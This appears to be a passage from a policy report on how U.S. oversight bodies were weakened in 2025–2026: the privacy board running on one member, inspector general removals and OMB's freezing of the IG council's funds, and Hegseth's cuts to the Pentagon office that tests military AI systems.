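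The board has also lost its quorum without any dismissals. According to the dates in PCLOB's list of members, it had fewer than the three members needed for a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018 and from July 2021 to February 2022. Including the period since January 2025, it has lacked a quorum for more than a quarter of the time since the rebuilt board's first members took office in August 2012. Presidents of both parties left seats empty, so a later president who wanted to disable the board had fewer members to remove.

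### The rules for a board of one

PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) updated the board's rules for working without a quorum. It is dated October 23, 2024, when the board still had four members, three months before the board needed the rules. According to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government filed the policy on April 23, 2025, as an exhibit in Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten's lawsuit, presumably to show that the board could do useful work without them.

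Under the policy, staff can continue projects that the board opened while it had a quorum. They may request documents from agencies, conduct interviews and receive briefings. They can publish the results as a "Staff Report" if all the remaining members approve and the report makes clear that no quorum voted for it. A remaining member can still testify and give advice, but only as an individual.

Nobody may do the following on behalf of the board:

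- advise on laws, regulations or policies
- report on counterterrorism programmes or on how agencies carry out an executive order
- ask the Attorney General for a subpoena
- send Congress the board's twice-yearly report, in place of which staff send a short notice that there is no quorum

Staff also cannot ask a department head for cooperation. If an agency withholds a document, the board's general counsel must raise the matter with counterparts there. The board therefore depends more on agencies' goodwill than before, although it never had much power to compel them.

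These terms let staff do more than they could after the board lost its quorum in 2017. Staff could then only "prepare background memos for future use", former member James Dempsey said in POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate*. The board could not issue a report, even if staff had finished the investigation. The Intercept found from internal emails that members had rushed to complete several classified reports, including one on the CIA, before the quorum lapsed.

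The 2024 policy gives Williams, as the sole remaining member, a great deal of control. Staff reports need unanimous approval from the members, which now means hers alone. She also supervises the staff and can restrict what they do. On the full board in 2023, she had one vote in five and was in the minority on Section 702. She cannot rewrite the policy, however, because that takes a majority of a board with a quorum.

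The policy also limits staff investigations to projects that were already open in January 2025. Under a similar rule, a cleared AI evaluator could finish testing one system but could not start testing a new one. This would limit the evaluator more than it limits the privacy board, because Congress revises surveillance law every few years, while AI developers release new models every few months. The evaluator's open projects would soon concern systems that the armed forces had replaced.

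### What the board's office produced

Williams described a limited, "sub-quorum" workload in February 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025). The office still completed a review of privacy safeguards for foreign intelligence collection that September, and in December it held a public forum on "debanking" and how counterterrorism finance tools affect Americans' privacy.

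By mid-November 2026 staff had also issued a report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. According to the summary in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, they credited the FBI for its effort but concluded that the process lacked rigour and clarity and did little to direct resources. This is evidence that the office still criticises the agencies it reviews. But its main criticism was that the process worked poorly, which an administration may find easier to accept than a finding that a programme is unlawful.

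### The Section 702 report of April 2026

Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and the FBI and other agencies can then search them for an American's name, phone number or email address. Each time the law has come up for renewal, the main dispute has been whether such a search should need a court's approval.

The board approved a new study of the programme in December 2024, and LeBlanc and Felten were working on it when they lost their accounts. The staff finished the study, and PCLOB published it as *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on April 2, 18 days before the law was due to expire. The project was meant to update the board's 2023 report, and that aim gives some support to the government's claim in court that Congress needed only an update.

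The staff still had access to classified information after the board lost its quorum. They received briefings from the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies, along with a large amount of classified material. They persuaded the agencies to declassify more information for the public version and sent a fuller classified version to Congress, the White House and the agencies. Williams and the staff thanked the intelligence agencies for their cooperation. The arrangement has not been tested with an agency that refuses to cooperate.

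Staff concluded that Section 702 "remains one of the country's most valuable tools" for foreign intelligence. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence brief contained information the NSA obtained through Section 702. Staff also judged that the changes Congress made in 2024, which included approval before each search for an American and audits afterwards, seemed to be working, but cautioned that it was too early to assess them fully. From April to November 2024, 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules.

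The report's summary emphasises that FBI searches for Americans fell by about 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The whole decline happened in the first year. Searches fell to 5,518 in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), then rose by about a third in 2025. The staff also reported that "sensitive" searches, which involve political, religious or media organisations or prominent people in them, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

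The staff's finding on compliance has outside support. The Justice Department's inspector general had written in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on a wide scale, and the court that supervises the programme had also seen improvement. A full board might well have agreed with that finding. It would have been more likely to split over the staff's concern that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of punishment were now making FBI agents search too little, which could lead the FBI to miss threats.

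The 2023 board found that Section 702 "poses significant privacy and civil liberties risks", especially from searches for Americans, in a passage quoted by Reason. Its majority wanted a court to approve those searches. The 2026 report's conclusion instead recommends money to modernise the FBI's computer systems. Congress tightened the rules between the two reports, so the change in tone may partly reflect a better-run programme.

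The 2023 report also showed where the members disagreed. Three of the five wrote separate statements, and Franklin told The Record that such statements had been the norm. The 2026 report has no dissent because the board's only member had to approve it, so Congress could not learn from it which conclusions LeBlanc and Felten would have challenged had they read the same classified files.

### The dispute over its standing

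The staff labeled the document a "Staff Report" on its cover and explained in the first footnote that the board had approved the project while it had a quorum but had not voted on the result. The report was legitimate under the 2024 policy.

Critics said the report was a poor substitute for one from the board. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nextgov it was "a BethCLOB report", combining Beth Williams's first name with the board's acronym, PCLOB. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called Williams "hostile to civil liberties concerns" and said nobody should take the report seriously. The board's spokesperson replied that its professional staff were following rules the board had adopted when it had a quorum.

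The staff did substantial work, and dismissing the report as one person's opinion ignores the records they examined. But the 2024 rules cannot provide the independence that critics found missing, because one member decided whether to publish the report. Williams also wrote an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702. She was entitled to give her view, but doing so made it harder to present the report as neutral.

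Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the 2023 report's classified annex had covered a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, and that the new report omitted it. Eddington (2026) quotes his statement in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The staff covered only changes since 2023, which might explain the omission, but people without a clearance cannot check this and would normally rely on the board to tell them.

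News coverage did not always distinguish a staff report from a board report. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the findings to the board and called it "an independent and bipartisan agency". The board's legal design fit that description, but its membership that day did not.

Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies had an interest in leaving the distinction vague. Eddington describes a booklet in which they argued that Section 702 needed no further limits because many bodies already oversaw it. A diagram in the booklet showed the privacy board alongside Congress and the courts. At the time, House Republican leaders were backing a bill to extend the law to October 2027 without a warrant requirement.

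Supporters of renewal found the report useful for a better reason. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the mostly academic law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggested that the report could reassure members of Congress who wanted to know whether the administration was carrying out the 2024 changes in good faith. The report does contain evidence on that question, but those legislators were relying on a board whose other members the same administration had dismissed.

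### Data transfers from the European Union

European law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift most of these restrictions by finding that a country's protection is adequate. It did so for participating American companies in July 2023, under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

The framework relies on an October 2022 executive order that limits American intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate and gives the privacy board a role in checking the safeguards. LeBlanc said in February 2025 that the removals had damaged relations with Europe on privacy.

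Philippe Latombe, a French legislator, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. When describing American oversight, it named the privacy board, inspectors general, the Intelligence Oversight Board and congressional committees, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. By then, Trump had removed most of the privacy board and many of the inspectors general.

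The removals did not change the outcome because the court asked whether protection was adequate "at the time of adoption", as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) explains. The framework was adopted in July 2023, when the board had five members. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on October 31, 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that this court has previously considered the situation at the time of the appeal. Under that approach, the removals could count against the framework.

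The removals would not necessarily end the Data Privacy Framework. The General Court also stressed that a separate body, the Data Protection Review Court, can review American intelligence activities after the fact. Mondaq's *Appeal Seeking Annulment of the Data Privacy Framework Dismissed* notes that the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changes, so it does not have to wait for a court ruling.

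The board's office has tried to show that it can still do its work. On September 25, 2025, three weeks after the ruling, it published its review of the executive order's safeguards. Under the 2024 policy, the review could not be a report of the board itself. In July 2026 Williams met Michael McGrath, the EU justice commissioner, to discuss the board's continuing role. The meeting suggests that the Commission was still willing to work with a one-member board, but not that a court would consider such a board sufficient.

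### Who sits on the board now

Williams was the only member named in the board's announcements up to mid-November 2026, which mentioned no nominee for the other four seats. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had urged Congress to hold up confirmations until the White House named people to fill the board.

The administration can restore a quorum when it wants one, as it did at the labour board, where two new members took office on January 7, 2026, less than a year after Wilcox's removal. Employers and unions had cases waiting there that only a quorum could decide. The privacy board has no such backlog, and agencies can cite its staff reports while it lacks a quorum, so the White House has less reason to restore one quickly.

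If Williams left before anyone joined her, even the staff reports would have to stop, because the policy forbids them when no members remain.

A D.C. Circuit panel heard the government's appeal in LeBlanc and Felten's case in November 2026, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. Felten's last possible day in office has passed, so a victory for the two men would bring back only LeBlanc and leave the board one member short of a quorum. Staff reports need the approval of every remaining member, so Williams could no longer publish one alone, and she and LeBlanc would both have to agree.

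## Inspector general offices after the removals: replacements and money, 2025 to 2026

President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 but left their offices in place. The offices' auditors and investigators kept their legal powers and published some reports that embarrassed the administration, including one about the Defense Secretary. But the offices in the Cabinet departments have since lost about a fifth of their staff, and some of their new heads are close to the officials they oversee. The White House budget office also cut off funding for the council that supports all the inspector general offices for almost seven weeks in 2025.

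### The Pentagon's new inspector general

The Defense Department had no confirmed inspector general for almost eleven months after Trump removed Robert Storch. Steven Stebbins ran the office in the meantime, according to *Pentagon*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The Senate received Trump's nomination of Platte Moring in June 2025 and confirmed him on December 18, according to The Citadel's *Citadel professor to serve as next inspector general*. He took office four days later.

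That was quick by the Pentagon's standards. Defense News' *Senate confirms Pentagon watchdog after seven-year vacancy* (2022) reported that the post had no confirmed holder from January 2016 until late 2022, when the Senate approved Storch by 92 votes to 3. Trump created the 2025 vacancy himself, unlike the earlier one, but its length is weak evidence of an attack on the office because the earlier gap ran through three presidencies.

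Moring was a less partisan choice than some of Trump's other nominees. He had prosecuted fraud at the Justice Department and retired from the Pennsylvania Army National Guard as a lieutenant colonel, according to ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*. From 2019 to 2021, he was a deputy general counsel to the leaders of the department he now audits. At his hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about nondisclosure agreements, which agencies may not use to stop employees from reporting abuses to Congress or an inspector general. Moring said if he found the Pentagon's agreements broke the law, he would publish his findings and tell Congress, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

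### Critical reports under acting heads

The best evidence that the removals did not silence the offices is a report that the Pentagon inspector general's office issued in late 2025, before Moring arrived. It examined Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen. The office found that he had sent secret information about the number of aircraft, their launch times and when they would strike, according to Bowman (2026), in *Another shake up at Pentagon as top general is ousted*. It concluded that this could have endangered American service members if anyone had intercepted the messages. Trump kept Hegseth in his job.

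An office with an acting head had therefore investigated the most powerful person in its own department and found against him. But one of Hegseth's chats had accidentally included a journalist, so the public already knew the main facts and would have noticed if the inquiry had been dropped. An inquiry into a classified programme that nobody outside has heard of would not have that protection.

Other offices criticised the administration. In June 2026 the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that the administration had pushed more than 30,000 people out of the Internal Revenue Service. The agency then had to give lower-level work to staff on higher salaries, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Education Department's inspector general reviewed the department's staff cuts and included a section on information the department had withheld. René Rocque, then the office's acting head,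 had complained to the Education Secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays". She lost the post shortly afterwards, according to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 NOTUS investigation based partly on interviews with 11 current and former staff.

At the U.S. Agency for International Development, Trump dismissed Inspector General Paul Martin a day after his office warned about the effects of dismantling the agency. PubKGroup reported that further audits critical of the aid cuts then stayed in draft under an acting head. Published reports can show that some offices still criticised the administration, but not how many other critical reports stayed in draft.

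### New heads with ties to the administration

Trump chose several replacements from the departments they would oversee or from Republican politics. Cheryl Mason had been a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs Secretary before she became that department's inspector general. Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's inspector general, is a former Republican congressman from New York. In 2026 he appeared with Trump at a campaign event and told the audience to "vote every Republican you can find". Broadwater (2026) also reports in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that some of the new inspectors general have shifted their attention from their own agencies to alleged fraud in the states.

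Mason's conduct is the best documented. NOTUS found from draft copies that she removed sections about the loss of primary care doctors from a report before it was published. She also ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems after the Secretary's staff complained that they were a distraction. Mason said that the deleted material was outside the report's scope, that the alerts had little effect, and that she alone makes the final decisions. An inspector general may have good editorial reasons to cut a draft, but ending public alerts after the department under review objected to them is harder to defend.

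The White House called Trump's nominees "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals". Eric Soskin, the former Transportation Department inspector general, argued in court for a closer relationship with the President, on the grounds that officials who have the President's confidence should get more cooperation from their departments.

The Department of Homeland Security offers a test of Soskin's argument. Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump appointed in his first term, was one of the few Cabinet-level inspectors general to keep his job. Trump's confidence may have helped him keep it, but the department still delayed or denied his office's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing only "management preference". In March 2026 he wrote to Congress about access to the department's databases, including one for counterintelligence, according to Public Citizen's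 *Undoing Accountability*.

The State Department, where much of the work is classified, still had no confirmed inspector general in August 2026.

### An eight-month wait at the intelligence community's office

The intelligence community's inspector general's office also had an acting head, Tamara Johnson, for much of 2025, until the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox in October. In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint with the office about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that a highly classified report had gone to too few people for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime.

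Johnson decided that the allegations, if true, would be an "urgent concern", a legal category that requires the office to inform Congress. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she wrote that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still had a right to take the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees, but it was so highly classified that Gabbard's own office first had to explain how to send it securely.

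The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). Gabbard's general counsel blamed the delay on "complexity in the classification", and Gabbard told Fox in December that she had not known about the problem. She gave final approval on January 30, 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2, more than eight months after the employee filed it and just as news reports revealed that it existed.

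The complaint may have been weak. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* reported that Fox wrote he would probably not have treated it as an urgent concern. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said Johnson had also found it not credible, although she had concluded this about only one of the two allegations. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, still had concerns after reading it.

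The complaint, whatever its merits, reached Congress late without anyone having to reject it. A cleared AI evaluator who found a dangerous fault in a classified system could face the same delay if the department that runs the system also decides how classified information about it may be shared.

### Hegseth's rules for complaints

On September 30, 2025, while the Signal investigation was still open, Hegseth ordered changes to how the military's inspectors general handle complaints. According to The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* and MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul, sparks oversight alarm*, they must:

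- decide within seven days whether a complaint is credible, and dismiss it if not
- identify the people who complain, who could previously stay anonymous
- keep track of repeat complaints

The seven days are working days, and investigators must also send updates every two weeks, according to Tully Rinckey, a law firm that reposted a news report on the memo. Task & Purpose reports that Hegseth wanted investigators to use AI in the first assessment.

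Hegseth said the old process had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". According to StratNews Global, some current and former officials agreed that service members use complaints to settle scores, because an open complaint can delay a promotion or retirement. Such delays harm people who have done nothing wrong. But Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the Air Force, said he knew of no data showing a crisis of serial complaints. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, expected fewer people to report abuse if they had to give their names.

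The memo's legal reach is uncertain. The Defense Secretary has the power to stop an inquiry only on certain national security subjects, and a general order to dismiss complaints after seven days does not fit easily within that power. House Oversight Democrats called the deadlines "potentially unlawful" and objected that the memo did not specify who would judge a complaint's credibility.

A seven-day limit would be especially hard to meet for a complaint about a classified AI system. If a tester reported that a contractor had changed the results of a trial, the evidence would be on a restricted network, and investigators might need more than a week just to get permission to look at it.

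### Fewer staff and fewer reports

Across the government, the number of reports barely changed in the first year, while prosecutions and civil actions rose. The figures below are for fiscal years, which start in October. The 2024 figures come from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and the 2025 figures come from the council's annual report, as summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *Strengthening Accountability* (2026).

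| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, inspections and evaluations | 2,042 | Close to 2,000 |
| Criminal prosecutions | 3,675 | Almost 4,000 |
| Civil actions | 1,015 | About 1,300 |

These numbers rule out a sudden collapse, but they are weak evidence about the new leadership, because Trump removed the inspectors general almost four months into fiscal year 2025 and a prosecution often follows years of investigation.

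The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares the number of reports that the Cabinet departments' inspectors general issued from October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports. By the end of May 2026, its staff was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024.

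A government shutdown accounts for some of the decline, and it alone could explain much of the 15 percent drop in audits. It lasted 43 days, almost a quarter of the six-month study period. The researchers discuss its effect on publication delays but do not appear to adjust the report counts for it. The counts also give a review of one clinic the same weight as a review of a whole department.

The pattern across departments is more persuasive. The offices at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development lost the largest shares of their staff (25 to 31 percent) and had the steepest falls in investigative reports (54 to 59 percent). A shutdown would not obviously explain why the same offices had both. Investigations are also easier to drop than audits, because fewer are required.

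Congress has kept the offices' funding roughly level on average since 2024, so congressional budget cuts did not cause the staff losses. Some of the most experienced employees took early retirement, according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). Piper calculates in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the administration has asked Congress to cut funding for the Cabinet offices by an average of 12 percent for fiscal year 2027.

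The Pentagon's office still does a good deal of work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* reports that the office's criminal investigators closed more than 125 fraud cases in six months, recovering over $2 billion and securing 61 convictions. Some of those cases probably began under Storch. Moring's office has also published a harsh report on the Navy's auditor general, whom witnesses accused of bullying her staff, but she was not one of the administration's political leaders.

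An audit that Moring's office opened on November 20, 2026, could provide more evidence about the office's independence. Democrats had asked for it after the Washington Post reported that companies with ties to Trump's sons had secured $3.2 billion in Pentagon contracts, loans and investments. The auditors will check whether officials followed the law and guarded against "improper influence" in making awards in several industries, including one the office calls "super intelligence", according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). The office started the audit 17 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It acknowledged that "limited resources" had restricted the scope. The audit concerns how the Pentagon chose its AI suppliers, so it will not show whether their systems work safely.

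### How the budget office closed the council

The chair of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency called the January 2025 removals unlawful. The council trains auditors, hosts websites and investigates complaints against inspectors general. It also chooses a lead inspector general for any overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* that the council named one for that war in June 2026, after questions from a senator.

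The council asked for a budget of $22.5 million for fiscal year 2026, according to CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. Only $1.85 million of that was to come from a direct appropriation. The rest comes from its 72 member offices and from tuition fees, and goes into a fund with no expiry date. A lapse in appropriations should therefore not have closed the council, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, could still do so through apportionment. The process has four steps:

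1. Congress makes money available, either by appropriating it or by letting a fund keep what it collects.
2. OMB apportions the money, which means that it releases set amounts for set periods or purposes. It can attach conditions in footnotes.
3. The agency pays staff and signs contracts, but the law forbids it to spend more than OMB has released.
4. If OMB releases nothing, the agency has to stop work, even though the money is still in its account.

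In late September 2025, OMB told the council, whose fund held $27.6 million, that it would release no money for the year starting October 1. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reported that the council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told Congress this was a "policy decision" made even though funds were available.

The council warned that it would have to furlough 25 permanent employees and stop legally required work. The websites of 28 inspector general offices went offline. The National Science Foundation's office lost its whistleblower page, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The offices could continue their audits because they have their own budgets, but the public had fewer ways to read the results or report a problem.

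### The legal ground, and how Congress answered

OMB gave a reason for withholding the money but cited no clear legal authority. A spokesperson said inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate Appropriations and Judiciary committees, wrote to OMB on September 29 to ask which law it was relying on. OMB's staff had told them the decision might be part of a review, and the senators replied that OMB could review the council while it stayed open.

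The Impoundment Control Act limits how a president can hold back money. He may ask Congress to cancel funding and withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session, according to *Impoundment Control Act* from GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. He may also delay some spending, but not for policy reasons. In 2019 the Office of Management and Budget used footnotes in nine apportionments to hold back about $214 million in military aid to Ukraine. GAO later found that this broke the Act.

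OMB's accusation of corruption looks like a policy reason too. OMB could best defend the withholding by saying it needed time to review the council's work, since the Act allows delays that arise from running a programme. But the spokesperson said the public "will no longer be funding this corruption", which does not sound like a temporary delay. The watchdog group CREW challenged the withholding in a lawsuit in December 2025.

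OMB partly gave way before then. On November 18 it released $4.287 million, which the council could use until January 30, 2026, and announced a review of the council's activities. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a copy of the apportionment, shows that OMB assigned the other $23.3 million to fiscal year 2027. This was probably less harsh than it looks, because the council usually carries a large balance from one year to the next. The $4.287 million was also close to what the council would spend in ten weeks under its budget request.

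The short deadline gave OMB more control than the amount did, because the council had to return for more money while OMB was reviewing it. OMB later added $3.07 million for the second quarter, according to OpenOMB, bringing the first-half total to about a third of the annual budget the council had requested. None of this required a vote in Congress. OMB's "Program Associate Director for Housing, Treasury and Commerce" approved the November release.

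The public could at least find out about this case. OMB had taken apportionment data off its public websites by the spring of 2025, which GAO considered contrary to OMB's duties, but the council's files are now available. A cleared AI evaluator's funding might be harder to trace. OpenOMB's *Office of the Inspector General* shows an apportionment for one inspector general's office with footnotes that refer to a classified attachment. If the evaluator's funds were in such an attachment, only people with clearances could see that OMB had withheld them.

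### The bill to abolish the council

House Republicans have proposed a bill, H.R. 9725, that would permanently abolish the council, give some of its work to OMB and eliminate the committee that investigates inspectors general, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). Under an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), inspectors general would still have to post their reports on a shared website, but OMB's director would decide how.

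In June 2026, GAO found flaws in how the government oversees inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). But OMB is part of the White House, and it had recently closed the council while calling inspectors general corrupt. Giving OMB the council's work would make the inspector general offices more dependent on the administration they examine.

The House Oversight Committee approved the bill before its August 2026 recess, according to POGO's *Congress should reject newest attempt to defang watchdogs*. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities. Democrats could then question OMB about the council, but the council would still need OMB to release its money.

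## Who tests military AI with a clearance, and how each office could be disabled

Five federal offices test the armed forces' AI systems or review how others test them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts at one of them, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office). He could do this without dismissing any Senate-confirmed official, so the rule for removing the office's head did not apply.

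The other four are:

- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the chief AI office), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon
- the Defense Department's inspector general
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department, which tests commercial AI models
- the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress

### What each office depends on

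None of the five offices has a board, so none can lose a quorum. The other three ways to disable an overseer are removal, loss of access and loss of funding.

| Office | Legal basis | Who can dismiss its head | Access to secrets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Statute | The President, who must tell Congress why | Legal right to all department records it needs, but the department controls clearances | Defense budget |
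| Chief AI office | Pentagon order | The Defense Secretary | Whatever the department allows | Defense budget |
| Pentagon inspector general | Statute | The President, after 30 days' notice with reasons | Legal right to records, but the Secretary can halt some inquiries | Own appropriation, which the White House budget office releases |
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision | The department's leadership | Depends on AI developers and on the agencies that hold the secrets | Commerce budget |
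| GAO | Statute | Congress, for stated reasons | Legal right to agency records, with limits on intelligence files | Own appropriation, which the White House budget office does not control |

GAO is the best protected. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot dismiss him. But GAO mostly reviews records others have made and does not run its own weapons tests. It published a framework for auditing AI in 2021, and in December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, according to GAO. By August 2026 it had not carried out any, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

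The Pentagon can also restrict the release of GAO's findings. In 2026 defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years. They labelled it "Controlled Unclassified Information", a category for sensitive but unclassified material, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

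The chief AI office has the weakest claim to independence because it is supposed to speed up the adoption of AI as well as help test it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers the frameworks the office has published for planning AI tests. That guidebook deals with developmental testing, which engineers and programme managers do while they are still building a system. The frameworks may be good, but the Defense Secretary can replace the office's head or reorganise the office without asking Congress.

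CAISI is outside the Pentagon, which gives it some distance from the people who field military systems. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. It has published evaluations of commercial models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's, and works with developers through voluntary agreements. It can therefore test a model before the military adopts it, but it needs the Pentagon's cooperation to see how the armed forces use it.

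The Pentagon's inspector general audits how the department manages AI. In 2020 the office examined how well the department protected its AI data, and it has since opened an audit of contract awards that covers some AI suppliers. The office could investigate whether officials had hidden a bad test result, but only if someone else had run the test.

### The operational test office and its law

The operational test office comes closest to a cleared AI evaluator, because it reviews tests of real military systems and is separate from the officials who buy them. Congress created it in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

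The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to choose the Director "solely on the basis of fitness" and without regard to party. The President may remove the Director but must "communicate the reasons" to both houses of Congress. The 1978 rule for inspectors general was nearly the same, but Congress later added stricter terms that do not cover the Director. Because the statute sets no deadline for giving the reasons, a president could dismiss the Director today and write to Congress afterwards.

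The office's right to information is stronger. The current statutory section, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the Director see "all records and data" in the Defense Department that the Director considers necessary. The Director can also send observers to any operational test and take concerns directly to the Defense Secretary. The Secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry, but the section includes no equivalent power over the Director's work.

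But the office's mandate only partly fits AI. The statute defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of "weapons, equipment, or munitions" or their key components. Software that picks targets for a missile would almost certainly count. A commercial language model that officers use to write plans is harder to classify, though "equipment" might cover it. The office can only advise on developmental testing, so it has no authority over many early decisions about how a model is built and checked.

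Before the cuts, the office (DOT&E) had dealt with comments on a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. In its January 2025 annual report, the office warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and other new technologies (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*), so some of the problems with AI testing are older than Hegseth's order.

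### Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025

Hegseth's two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. No more than one of the civilians could be a senior executive, the top rank of the career service. The memo also:

- put all the office's senior executives on leave immediately
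- gave the department seven days to send layoff notices
- ended contractor support within seven days, and barred requests for new contractors for 60 days
- sent civilians employed by the armed services back to those services

Hegseth put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge as acting head.

He wrote that a "comprehensive internal review" had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said that an internal study had recommended the smaller staff and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

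One reasonable argument for a smaller office is that the armed services run most operational tests themselves and a second layer of review takes time. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But as of May 2026, the department had not given Congress a justification for the cuts or the analysis of their effects that Congress had demanded, according to the letter published by the Office of Senator Warren. The department had acknowledged in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, took part in the internal review.

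### How many people the office lost

Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which cites GAO. Hegseth cut the authorised positions to 30, a fall of 76 percent. The Washington Times (2025) reported a smaller workforce at the time of the order, with 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform. Some of the gap might come from civilians on the armed services' payrolls, whom the order sent back to their services.

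GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also gives authorised civilian positions by unit, which add up to 89 before the order.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
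| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By these figures, the office lost two-thirds of its positions in about a month and then regained 15. The cyber unit almost returned to its old size, while the land unit kept only about a quarter of its positions. None of the units specialises in AI, so an AI system goes to the team that covers its weapon or network. An AI targeting system for ground troops would probably go to the land team.

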